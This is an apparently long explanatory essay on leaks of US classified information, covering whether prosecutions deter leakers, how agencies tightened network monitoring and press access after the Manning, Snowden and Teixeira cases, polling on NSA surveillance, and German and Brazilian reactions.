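Officials intend punishment to deter further leaks. An FBI official said the Perez-Lugones indictment "sends a clear message to all clearance holders", according to SMNewsNet's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention*. A spokesman for *The New York Times* also told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that such prosecutions "are designed to discourage sources".

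The best evidence that punishment deters leaks comes from reporters. Leonard Downie, the *Washington Post* editor who had handled the secret-prisons story, interviewed 30 experienced Washington journalists for a report published by the Committee to Protect Journalists in October 2013. They told him that officials had become afraid to talk, and none could remember a precedent for the Obama administration's campaign against leaks. Scott Shane of the *New York Times* said that most of his sources had discussed information in a grey zone between classified and unclassified, and were now scared to do so.

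*With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), a report by Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, reached similar conclusions from interviews with 46 journalists, as well as lawyers and officials. Reporters described sources who had stopped returning calls or would meet only in person. Many reporters had started using encryption and disposable phones, and said that stories took longer as a result. They blamed the prosecutions, but also the surveillance that Snowden had revealed and agencies' closer monitoring of their employees.

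Neither study shows how much of the effect was due to the prosecutions. The interviewers chose people who covered national security and had reason to dislike the government's policy, and nobody had asked the same questions ten years earlier. A Pew Research Center survey of 671 investigative journalists, published in 2015, found a smaller effect. About 14 percent said worry about surveillance had kept them from pursuing a story or contacting a source in the past year, or had made them think of leaving the field. But Pew asked reporters about themselves, so the survey may have missed the effect on sources who were too frightened to contact a reporter.

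Deterrence is hard to measure because the evidence, which consists of news stories, referrals and sometimes prosecutions, comes only from leaks that happened. Someone who decides against leaking leaves no trace and has every reason not to mention it. A fall in leaks wouldn't prove that punishment deters, since there might have been fewer secrets worth exposing. The rise in referrals in 2017 could mean that more officials were leaking, or only that agencies had become keener to report leaks.

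Some individual cases suggest that the threat of punishment does not deter determined people. The first Snowden story appeared two days after Manning's trial began. Snowden had followed the earlier prosecutions, and later said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. He seems to have learned from Drake to take documents, so that nobody could dismiss his claims, and to leave the country first. If the allegations against Brinksman are true, he opened the first of the five reports in March 2026, about two months after the FBI sent its clear message.

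Research on ordinary crime offers a partial explanation. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. For leaks, that likelihood has been perhaps one in fifty, so one would expect weak deterrence. But someone deciding whether to call a reporter probably doesn't know that figure, and remembers instead that Winner went to prison over one document.

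People respond differently to the threat of punishment. An official with a family, a pension and a security clearance has a lot to lose, and might have given a reporter a few carefully chosen facts and left out the dangerous ones. Teixeira, who posted secrets to impress his friends, doesn't appear to have weighed the risk much. If harsh punishment mostly deters careful people, the remaining leaks will tend to come from the reckless and the very committed, and may contain more material that should have stayed secret.

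This is plausible, though nobody has shown it with data. Careful people are also better at not getting caught. Most of the officials behind the 2005 stories, who handed over few documents, remain unidentified. That kind of caution now protects officials less, because database logs record who opens a report.

Prosecutions may also discourage the complaints the government says it wants. In July 2007, armed FBI agents looking for the source of the wiretapping story searched the homes of three retired NSA employees and a former congressional aide. All four had complained about the same program as Drake, three of them in a formal submission to the Pentagon's inspector general. None turned out to be the source, and the government never charged them.

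## How do agencies tighten secrecy after a leak?

Prosecuting a leaker can take years. In the meantime, the agency that lost the documents usually starts by trying to stop anyone else from using the same method to take more. Officials then extend some of these measures to the whole government.

### Disc drives and diplomatic cables

Chelsea Manning copied her files from SIPRNet, the military's shared network for material up to the Secret level, and carried them out on discs. Two Pentagon officials described the network to a Senate committee as a classified internet (Takai and Ferguson, 2011, *Joint Statement for the Record*). It linked about 2,000 military sites and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the Defense Department. A search could return documents from any connected agency, and much of the material had little or no further access control.

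By March 2011 the department had disabled copying to discs and memory sticks on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. If there was roughly one machine per user, some 50,000 machines could still make copies, though under stricter controls. The department was also issuing smart cards so it could tell who was opening what. Takai and Ferguson conceded that this had limits. It could keep a financial analyst away from intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data, and Manning had been an intelligence analyst.

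In November 2010, as WikiLeaks prepared to publish State Department cables, the department cut SIPRNet off from its cable database, according to Kennedy (2011), in *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy*. The database stayed on JWICS, a more restricted network, and the department went on sending cables automatically to more than 65 agencies. The change affected only a small part of the traffic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011) quotes Kennedy's figures of about 250,000 cables posted on SIPRNet and 2.4 million sent through other systems in the same period. But people who had only SIPRNet could no longer search the database for cables that nobody had thought to send them.

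In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). It requires every agency that uses classified networks to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, run an insider-threat program and assess its own compliance each year. A task force led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence writes minimum standards that bind the whole executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* traced the order directly to WikiLeaks. The order seems to have lasted, since the task force's web page, *NITTF Policy & Legal*, still listed it as a core document in March 2026.

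### What an insider-threat program does

An insider-threat program looks for people who might misuse their access, including leakers, spies and potentially violent employees. According to the Department of Defense's *NITAM Briefing Script*, a training text, there are 26 minimum standards for these programs, including a technical capability to monitor what users do on networks.

Software logs who opens, searches for, prints or copies a file. Analysts can compare those logs with normal activity to spot, for example, a technician who suddenly reads hundreds of reports on Ukraine. They may also consider behavioural signs, such as unexplained money, debts or open anger at an employer. Employees must report colleagues who behave suspiciously.

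Auditors have mostly found these programs incomplete. *Insider Threats* (2015), by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that only three of the six parts of the Defense Department it examined had developed a baseline of normal activity. The department didn't issue the fuller guidance that the auditors wanted until July 2019, nearly eight years after Obama's order. Defense One (2023) reported that the Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons, still lacked seven required measures in 2023, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. These audits check whether an agency has set up the parts of a program, so they provide little evidence about whether a complete program would catch anyone.

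The worst known failure was at the CIA. In 2016 someone stole a huge collection of the agency's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers. An internal CIA report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, called security in the unit "woefully lax". About six years after Manning's leak, staff shared administrator passwords and the unit had no effective controls on removable media.

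Obama's order forbids these programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, but monitoring software can't easily distinguish a protected complaint from other messages. Letters declassified in 2018 show that routine monitoring of CIA computers had picked up emails from congressional staff about whistleblower complaints.

### System administrators and reporters

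Edward Snowden had worked as a system administrator, which gave him far more access than an ordinary analyst had. In August 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that the agency would cut the number of its administrators by about 90 percent. The agency also drew up 40 measures called "Secure-the-Net". One barred anyone from entering a data centre or machine room alone, so a person trying to steal data there would need a colleague to help or fail to notice.

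The Pentagon's inspector general later audited seven of the 40 measures. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four, including the two-person rule and a second login step for administrators, and had reduced the number of administrators. But according to Government Executive (2017), it had not effectively reduced the wider group of users with special privileges or the number of people authorised to transfer data. It had also not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users, which was probably the measure most relevant to Snowden.

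The inspector general's report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, came out on 29 August 2016. Two days earlier, FBI agents had arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA and taken secret files home for about twenty years.

In March 2014 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, issued a directive requiring intelligence employees to get permission before discussing intelligence matters with a reporter and to report any unplanned conversation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Directive Bars Unauthorized Contacts with News Media* (2014) notes that the rule does not distinguish between classified and unclassified information, so an employee who explains a published budget figure to a reporter without permission breaks it. Clapper's spokesman traced the directive to a review that followed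 leaks in 2012, according to the Benton Institute's *Clapper signs strict new media directive*, although it is often grouped with the reactions to Snowden.

### What Teixeira's colleagues knew

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. The Air Force inspector general found that members of his unit knew of as many as four incidents in which he read intelligence he didn't need, but had not fully reported them above squadron level, according to The Daily Beast. Three of them knew they had a duty to tell security officials and deliberately did not, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought that if any of them had spoken up, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier.

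Benjamin (2023), in *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, names the unit's poor security culture as the other main cause. Commanders had encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work. This made it harder to say that Teixeira had no legitimate reason to read a particular report.

After the Discord leaks, the Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023), it removed the Air National Guard wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission, which other units were still performing in December 2023. The investigation ended in August, but the Air Force released the findings only after learning that *The Washington Post* was about to publish its own account, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines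 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*.

The Pentagon also shortened its distribution lists for sensitive briefings. In July 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered plans for equipment to detect phones in secure rooms and for a new office to oversee user monitoring. These steps address real gaps, but the main failure in Teixeira's case was that people saw the warning signs and didn't report them. Punishing 15 of those people may encourage others to report, or it may lead commanders to avoid learning about problems.

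### Polygraphs, Congress and the Pentagon press corps

In 2025 several departments began using polygraphs, or lie detectors, specifically to find leakers. The Department of Homeland Security started in March and the FBI soon followed. *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. That autumn *The Washington Post* described a draft Pentagon plan for nondisclosure agreements and random polygraphs at its headquarters.

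Polygraphs are a poor tool for finding a few guilty people among thousands. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A test lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people would let eight spies pass. Alerts from network logs have the same problem, because leakers are very rare among people with clearances.

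After an assessment of the Iran strikes leaked in June 2025, the White House said it would post less classified material on the network Congress uses to read it. Officials gave no public evidence that anyone in Congress was the source. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to get approval from the department's legislative office before dealing with Congress. Most legislators already knew little about secret programs, so these limits weakened oversight, and there is no sign that the limits would have stopped the leak.

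In October 2025 the Pentagon also introduced a policy that allowed it to revoke the credentials of any reporter who asked for information the department did not want to release, according to Mother Jones' *Judge Sides With New York Times Against Pentagon’s Press Restrictions* (2026). Dozens of reporters handed in their badges, and even Fox News refused to comply. *The New York Times* sued. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the rights to free speech and due process, partly because reporters could not tell which routine practices might lead to the loss of their credentials, according to AP's *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to policy* (2026).

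The Pentagon responded by closing the corridor where reporters had worked and requiring an escort for every journalist in the building. Friedman ruled against parts of the new policy on 9 April, but an appeals panel voted two to one to let the escorts continue (Blackburn, 2026, *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*). Around the start of July a judge ordered the Pentagon to lift the requirement for *Times* journalists, and on 16 July the appeals court again sided with the Pentagon (Singh, 2026, *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists*). At a hearing on 16 November one appeals judge said the department had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, 2026, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

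Escorting reporters at the Pentagon makes it harder for them to talk to officers unobserved, and much of that talk is probably unclassified. Escorts would not have prevented the leaks by Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, none of whom needed to meet a reporter there.

Controls on classified networks also don't help when senior officials go around them. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth sent details of imminent air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app, that included a journalist someone had added by mistake. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee then asked for a review of the Pentagon's rules on sharing secrets through such apps. The department's inspector general published the review that December (DoD OIG, 2025). A companion report found that Hegseth had broken department policy.

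### What agencies lose when they share less

SIPRNet was so open partly because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had shared too little information. In early 2000 the CIA knew that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put them on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission wanted agencies to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of keeping information from someone who could use it.

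Thomas Ferguson told senators that the military had accepted the second risk when it opened its databases. Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011) quotes him as saying, "We took a risk". In *Statement of Ranking Member Susan M. Collins* (2011), Senator Collins, who had co-sponsored a 2004 law on information sharing, nevertheless warned against a "knee-jerk retreat".

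Julian Assange had predicted such a retreat in 2006, the year he founded WikiLeaks, and he welcomed it. In essays and blog posts he argued that a government whose plans would provoke resistance has to hide them, but its planners still have to communicate. He compared them to nails in a board joined by twine, with heavier twine for more important links. He thought the group's power depended on how much information passed through these links. Leaks would frighten its leaders into cutting links, and the group would then suffer what he called a "secrecy tax": it would think more slowly, make worse decisions and become easier to replace. On this theory, a leak can weaken the group even if the public ignores what it reveals. Assange expected open organisations to suffer much less because they had less to hide.

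The State Department's withdrawal from SIPRNet is the kind of cut in internal communication that Assange had in mind, though its effect was probably modest, since 2.4 million cables were sent by other routes. His claim that leaks mainly hurt unjust organisations is weaker. Diplomats have honest reasons to keep a source's name secret, and the public was harmed when the CIA kept information from the FBI before 2001. Assange and the 9/11 Commission agreed that an organisation becomes less competent when its members stop sharing information. In a secret AI project, safety researchers could be among the first to lose access, and they might need test results from several compartments to notice a dangerous pattern.

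### Fewer leaks, or faster arrests?

Early on, officials claimed in answers to the Senate, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), that simply knowing the military could monitor SIPRNet deterred people. Nobody has shown that leaks became rarer, and the number of referrals to the Justice Department isn't enough to tell whether they did.

There is better evidence that investigators now identify leakers faster. In 2017 the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report Reality Winner leaked, and the FBI arrested her before *The Intercept* published it. Agents arrested Teixeira a week after the first newspaper stories about his leak. In 2024 they arrested Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, less than four weeks after documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran appeared online.

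The controls may also have reduced how much leakers take. Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents. Later, Winner printed a single report, and Teixeira, who typed up notes and then photographed printouts, shared hundreds of documents. But the theft of the CIA's hacking tools shows that bulk copying was still possible where an agency neglected basic controls.

In the cases of Winner, Teixeira and Rahman, the investigation began because the documents had reached journalists or the internet. Some insider-threat programs may have stopped people before they leaked anything, without publicity, so the known cases could make the programs look worse than they are. But the CIA didn't learn that its hacking tools had been stolen until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017, about a year after the theft. The agency concluded in its own report that it might still be unaware of the theft if a foreign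 state had taken the files and not published them.

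## How does public opinion move after a leak?

An agency can tighten its own secrecy without voters' approval, but an exposed program is harder to keep if voters turn against it. The Snowden disclosures are the best case for studying such a shift because American pollsters began calling people within a day or so of the first story, and some repeated the same questions for years.

### The first polls on the NSA

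Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013), a poll taken with *The Washington Post* on 6–9 June, found that 56 percent of Americans considered the tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Within days, Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) found that 37 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved. ABC News' *Most Back NSA Surveillance Efforts* (2013) then found 58 percent in favour.

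Pew also asked a plainer question that June and repeated it in July for *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) and the following January for *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014).

| Dates | Pollster | What the question described | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 June 2013 | Pew Research Center | "secret court orders to track telephone call records of millions of Americans" to investigate terrorism | 56 | 41 |
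| 9–10 June 2013 | CBS News | "collecting phone records of ordinary Americans" to reduce the threat of terrorism | 38 | 58 |
| 10–11 June 2013 | Gallup | Obtaining phone and internet companies' records to compile call logs and internet communications, as part of investigating terrorism | 37 | 53 |
| 12–16 June 2013 | ABC News | "extensive records of phone calls, as well as internet data related to specific investigations" | 58 | 39 |
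| 12–16 June 2013 | Pew Research Center | "the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts" | 48 | 47 |
| 17–21 July 2013 | Pew Research Center | The same | 50 | 44 |
| 15–19 January 2014 | Pew Research Center | The same | 40 | 53 |

Most of the spread in the June results must come from how the questions were worded, because the public can't have changed its mind three times in ten days. The two questions that got majority support mentioned either court orders or "specific investigations", though the second phrase does not accurately describe a program that collected nearly everyone's phone records.

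In July 2013, Pew Research Center asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour a data-collection program, varying the description at random (*Government Surveillance*, 2013). Adding "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and calling the program part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9. Support was also higher for collecting dates and numbers than for collecting what was said or written. Whether the program covered phone calls or email made almost no difference. Support ranged from 16 percent for the least reassuring description to 41 percent for the most reassuring.

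Even the most reassuring description of a program the government might run had more opponents than supporters, although half the public approved of the real program in a survey that same month. Pew Research Center suggests that people judge a possible program differently from an existing one. If so, a program that a leak exposes after years of operation may get more support than it would have got as a proposal. But Pew didn't randomly vary whether the question described the program as possible or existing, so this is only a likely explanation.

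On the question that Pew repeated word for word, approval fell by 8 points between June 2013 and January 2014, or by 10 from July, and disapproval rose by 6. The shift was larger than sampling error but modest. The 56 percent of June 2013 and the 40 percent of January 2014 come from different questions, so the 16-point gap between them does not measure a fall in support.

Many people who approved of the program did not believe the official description of it. In July, 70 percent of Americans thought the government was using the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism, and 63 percent thought it was collecting the contents of calls and emails, which officials denied. About a quarter believed someone had listened to their calls or read their emails, and 40 percent of that group still approved of the program.

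### How the parties changed places

Overall public opinion was similar after the NSA stories of 2006 and 2013, but Republicans were more accepting in the first case and Democrats in the second. In January 2006, when George W. Bush was president, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats accepted the warrantless wiretapping that *The New York Times* had just revealed. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats accepted the phone-records program.

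Only the later program was backed by court orders, so a Democrat could consistently have opposed the first and accepted the second. Gallup's polls offer a closer comparison. In May 2006 it asked about another NSA program, a database of phone records obtained from three phone companies. Nationally, 43 percent approved and 51 percent disapproved, not far from the 2013 figures, and Republicans were more favourable than Democrats. In 2013 Democrats approved by 49 to 40 percent, while Republicans disapproved by 63 to 32. Gallup attributed the switch to the change of president, which is very probably right.

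In 2006, 59 percent of Democrats but only 26 percent of Republicans thought the news media should report secret anti-terrorism methods. By July 2013 the gap had nearly closed, with 45 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans holding that view.

The parties have since switched positions again. In August 2021, with Joe Biden in office, AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) found that 74 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats opposed warrantless monitoring of phone calls within the United States. By early summer 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, YouGov (2025) found that 36 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats considered the collection of Americans' phone and internet data justified. Many voters may therefore judge a leaked program by which president is running it, and the program's supporters can change when a new president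 takes over.

The Snowden stories don't seem to have hurt Obama much at first. His approval rating was 51 percent in early May and 49 percent in mid-June, according to Pew Research Center (2013). It had dropped to 43 percent by January 2014, but by then the government had also botched the launch of its health-insurance website.

### Snowden and the young

People could dislike both the program and the man who exposed it. In polls taken on the same dates in June 2013, ABC News found 43 percent in favour of charging Snowden with a crime, while Pew found 54 percent in favour of prosecuting whoever was responsible for the leak. ABC News' *Attitudes Shift Against Snowden; Fewer than Half Say NSA is Unjustified* (2013) reported that support for charging him had risen to 53 percent by July. Support then stayed about the same.

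Public opinion of the NSA worsened between July and November 2013. The share of Americans who thought the agency was intruding on some people's privacy without justification rose from 40 to 48 percent, according to ABC News' *Many View NSA Intrusions as Unjustified* (2013). In the same polling, the share who thought Snowden had harmed national security rose from 49 to 60 percent. In January 2014, 45 percent of people who disapproved of the surveillance still wanted the government to prosecute Snowden.

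Opinion of Snowden differed more by age than by party. In the November poll, 56 percent of adults under 30 said he had done the right thing, compared with 32 percent of older adults. Only 35 percent of the younger group wanted him charged, compared with 57 percent of older adults. But young people were not much more opposed to the program itself. In July, 46 percent of people under 30 approved of it, compared with 51 percent of those over 65. Young people had also paid the least attention to the phone-records story, with only 12 percent following it very closely in June.

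### After the attacks of 2014 and 2015

Since 2004 Pew has asked whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties or that they have not gone far enough to protect the country. In October 2010, 47 percent worried more about protection and 32 percent worried more about civil liberties. In July 2013 civil liberties became the more common concern for the first time, by 47 percent to 35.

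That lead was gone by September 2014, just after Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, released videos of its members beheading American journalists. In January 2015, as gunmen attacked the *Charlie Hebdo* magazine and a kosher supermarket in Paris, 49 percent were more worried about protection and 37 percent about civil liberties. Pew Research Center's *Terrorism Worries Little Changed; Most Give Government Good Marks for Reducing Threat* (2015) describes this as little changed since September, so the Paris attacks cannot explain the shift. After larger attacks in Paris that November and a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December, the figures were 56 and 28 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of Government's Handling of Terrorism Fall to Post-9/11 Low* (2015).

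It is hard to say how much of the reversal Islamic State caused, because Pew didn't ask the question between July 2013 and September 2014. Concern about civil liberties may have been fading for months before the first video appeared.

The balance later shifted toward civil liberties. In the late summer of 2016, concern about protection still led concern about civil liberties by 49 to 33 percent. But in a survey of registered voters in February 2017, a month after Trump took office, 52 percent were more worried about civil liberties and 38 percent about protection. The change of president probably contributed to the shift.

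### The Pentagon Papers and WikiLeaks

Pollsters asked much less about the Pentagon Papers. A Gallup poll in the summer of 1971 found that just over half of Americans had heard about the articles. Of those, nearly six in ten said the newspapers were right to publish them, and about three in ten said they were not.

Polls show no sign that the Pentagon Papers turned Americans against the Vietnam War, which most already considered a mistake. When Gallup asked whether the United States had made a mistake in sending troops, 24 percent said yes in August 1965, 53 percent in August 1968 and 61 percent in May 1971, the month before the first article. The share was 60 percent when Gallup next asked, in January 1973. The polls could have missed a brief rise in between, and the leak may have hardened the views of people who already opposed the war, which this question wouldn't detect.

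Americans viewed WikiLeaks' release of diplomatic cables less favorably than the NSA leak. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, 53 percent said the release had harmed the public interest and 29 percent said it had served it. Pew Research Center (2013) compared these figures with those for the NSA leak, which 49 percent thought had served the public interest and 44 percent thought had harmed it. One likely reason is that the cables did not reveal a program aimed at Americans.

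The release of Afghan war reports in July 2010 may have slightly reduced support for the war. Gallup found that 43 percent called the war a mistake in the week after publication, up from 38 percent earlier in the month. But a five-point change is close to what sampling error alone could produce, and the fighting was also going badly that summer.

### The long fall in trust

The timing of Americans' loss of faith in their government doesn't fit very well with the common view that the Pentagon Papers caused it. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running university survey, the share of people who said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time" fell from 77 percent in 1964 to 54 percent in 1970. It was 53 percent in 1972, the year after the leak, then dropped to 36 percent in 1974, when the Watergate scandal forced Richard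 Nixon to resign.

The leak may still have damaged public trust indirectly, because the two Plumbers behind the break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist went on to organise the Watergate burglary. If so, the government's response to the leak damaged trust more than the history of the war that the newspapers printed.

Trust in government was already low when the Snowden disclosures began. In Pew's continuation of the series, 26 percent trusted the government in January 2013 and 19 percent did in October, but a budget dispute had shut down much of the government that month. By February 2014 trust had recovered to 24 percent. The latest figure, from September 2025, is 17 percent, one of the lowest on record. Too much else has happened since 2013 to determine how much of this decline, if any, came from leaks.

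### Did people behave differently?

In Pew's surveys of late 2014 and early 2015, 87 percent of Americans had heard at least something about the surveillance programs. Of those, 34 percent said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018). The steps were mostly simple, and few people had started to encrypt their messages. A Pew researcher said in a radio interview carried by WFDD, a North Carolina station, that about 17 percent had changed their social media privacy settings and 14 percent had talked more in person.

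People don't always accurately report what they do online, so researchers have also looked at traffic. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He compared traffic after June 2013 with the trend before it. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), he reported that views, which had been rising, immediately fell by nearly 30 percent and then kept declining. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

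That is a large effect, and it may be an overestimate. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent many people to some of these articles, so part of the fall in June could have been traffic returning to normal. Comparison articles on other subjects wouldn't correct for this.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, compares how often Google users in 11 countries searched for 282 terms before and after the disclosures. People rated each term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the American government, or to embarrass them in front of a friend. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly two points on Google's scale of 0 to 100. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell. Because the study compares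 terms with one another in the same weeks, a general change in Google use can't explain the result, though news about a particular subject might.

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), Sören Preibusch of Microsoft examined American users' Bing searches and Internet Explorer browsing. Interest in Snowden and the surveillance story jumped in June 2013 and soon faded, while interest in privacy and in tools for protecting it barely grew. This is compatible with the other two results, because skipping an article about car bombs takes no effort, whereas browsing anonymously requires finding the software, learning to use it and putting up with slower pages. Even so, the two-point drop seems a better guide to the typical user than the 30 percent drop on a few dozen alarming subjects.

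### Attention faded before suspicion did

Most of the public never followed the Snowden story closely. In its first week, 27 percent of Americans were following the news about phone records very closely, fewer than the 33 percent who had followed the similar story in 2006. When Obama announced changes to the program in January 2014, half of the public heard nothing about them and 41 percent heard only a little. A Pew survey under way at the time found the same level of approval for the surveillance among people interviewed before and after the speech. Most of those who had heard about the changes thought they would do little for privacy.

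Opinion on the program moved by eight to ten points over about seven months. The change on civil liberties was larger, about 15 points since 2010, but it had disappeared within 14 months of Pew's July 2013 survey. Suspicion of the government's data collection lasted longer. Pew Research Center's *The state of privacy in post-Snowden America* shows that in the mid-2010s large majorities still doubted there were adequate limits on it. About as many people believed in 2017 as in 2013 that the government used the data for other purposes.

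In a 2025 YouGov survey, 56 percent of Americans called the collection of their phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion and 24 percent called it justified. YouGov surveyed volunteers from an online panel and asked a different question, so the result should not be treated as a continuation of Pew's telephone polls. The survey also came twelve years after Snowden's leak, which happened when many of the youngest respondents were in primary school.

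## How do foreign governments react?

Foreigners had more reason than Americans to object to the NSA, because they were its lawful targets, but they had no vote in American elections. Their governments could protest, change their own laws, reduce cooperation with the United States, or take steps that cost it money. After the Snowden disclosures they mostly protested, and the most expensive consequence for American companies came from a complaint by an Austrian law student.

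### Cancelled visits and angry phone calls

In September 2013, Brazilian television used Snowden's documents to report that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications and on Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington planned for October and told the UN General Assembly that the spying broke international law. She visited Washington in June 2015.

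Brazil may also have retaliated against the United States when it chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, for a contract worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances, but the government publicly cited price, performance and access to the technology.

In October 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel called Barack Obama about evidence that the NSA had targeted her mobile phone. The White House said it was not monitoring her communications and would not do so, but did not say whether it had in the past. Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable. A German prosecutor opened an investigation in 2014 and dropped it a year later for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. Germany asked for a "no-spy" agreement and never got one, though Obama promised in January 2014 not to monitor the leaders of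 close allies without a compelling national-security reason.

Brazil and Germany then sponsored a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote that December. It affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and asked states to review their surveillance. The resolution wasn't binding, and the United States and its closest intelligence partners had negotiated weaker language about spying across borders before it was adopted. *Taking Stock of Snowden's Disclosures Two Years On*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the resolution does not reflect real agreement among states on how surveillance relates to human rights.

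Germany made its sharpest protest in July 2014, when it told the CIA's station chief in Berlin to leave. Allies rarely do this in public. The immediate cause was the arrest of an employee of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, on suspicion of selling documents to the CIA. A year of news stories about the NSA had probably made it harder to settle the matter quietly.

*Outrage without Consequences?* (Dimmroth, Steiger and Schünemann, 2017) found that security cooperation between Germany and the United States continued despite the public anger. In 2015 the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, stopped giving the NSA internet data from a listening station in Bavaria because the Americans would not justify their search terms, but it resumed early the next year. Germany relied on American warnings about terrorist plots, so a long break could have hurt it more than it hurt the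 NSA.

### Germany investigates its own spies

The Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, opened an inquiry in March 2014, mainly into American spying. It soon learned that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had for years run search terms supplied by the NSA, some of them aimed at European governments and companies. In October 2015 the BND's president and a senior official admitted to the PKGr, the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services, that the BND had also used its own search terms relating to EU and NATO countries. Schaller describes in the *German Law Journal* how the "NSA affair" increasingly became a "BND affair".

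Merkel told Germany's inquiry into NSA spying in February 2017 that she had not known her own intelligence service was spying on allies. The government had refused to bring Snowden to Germany to testify. The inquiry's final report ran to more than 1,800 pages but contained little consensus (Chase, 2017, *Committee on NSA spying presents final report*).

By then parliament had already passed a new law, in 2016. No statute had previously covered the BND's interception of communications between foreigners abroad. The new law let the service search foreign traffic without suspecting anyone in particular, and store records of who contacted whom for six months. Chase (2016), in *Germany reforms its intelligence service*, reported that it also strengthened supervision. Wetzling, in *New Rules for SIGINT Collection in Germany*, noted that the law restricted the collection of foreigners' data, which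 few countries did, and required a panel of judges to authorise most untargeted collection. He was not very impressed by the result, and subtitled *Germany's intelligence reform* (Wetzling 2017) "More surveillance, modest restraints and inefficient controls".

A group made up mostly of foreign journalists challenged the law and largely won in May 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court's *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020) explains that German officials must respect the privacy of communications and the freedom of the press even when they spy on foreigners in other countries. Parliament had assumed that they did not have to. The judges found that the law did not limit surveillance to sufficiently specific purposes, gave journalists and lawyers too little protection, and lacked comprehensive independent oversight. But they accepted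 that bulk surveillance abroad could be constitutional, and left the law in force until the end of 2021 so that parliament could fix it.

The ruling also set constitutional conditions for working with foreign services. The BND may not use a partner to get around German limits, for example by accepting data that the partner collected by spying on Germany. It must thoroughly check any search terms a partner supplies, and the partner must explain them, which the NSA had refused to do in 2015. The BND may hand over unfiltered records of who contacted whom only when there are specific signs of an identifiable danger, and the partner must promise to delete them within six months.

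Germany's parliament passed a law in 2021 that created an independent control council, partly staffed by former senior judges. The BND kept its bulk surveillance powers. Wetzling and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted lawmakers to also let someone argue against the government when it applied for a bulk warrant.

### Britain gives its secret powers a statute

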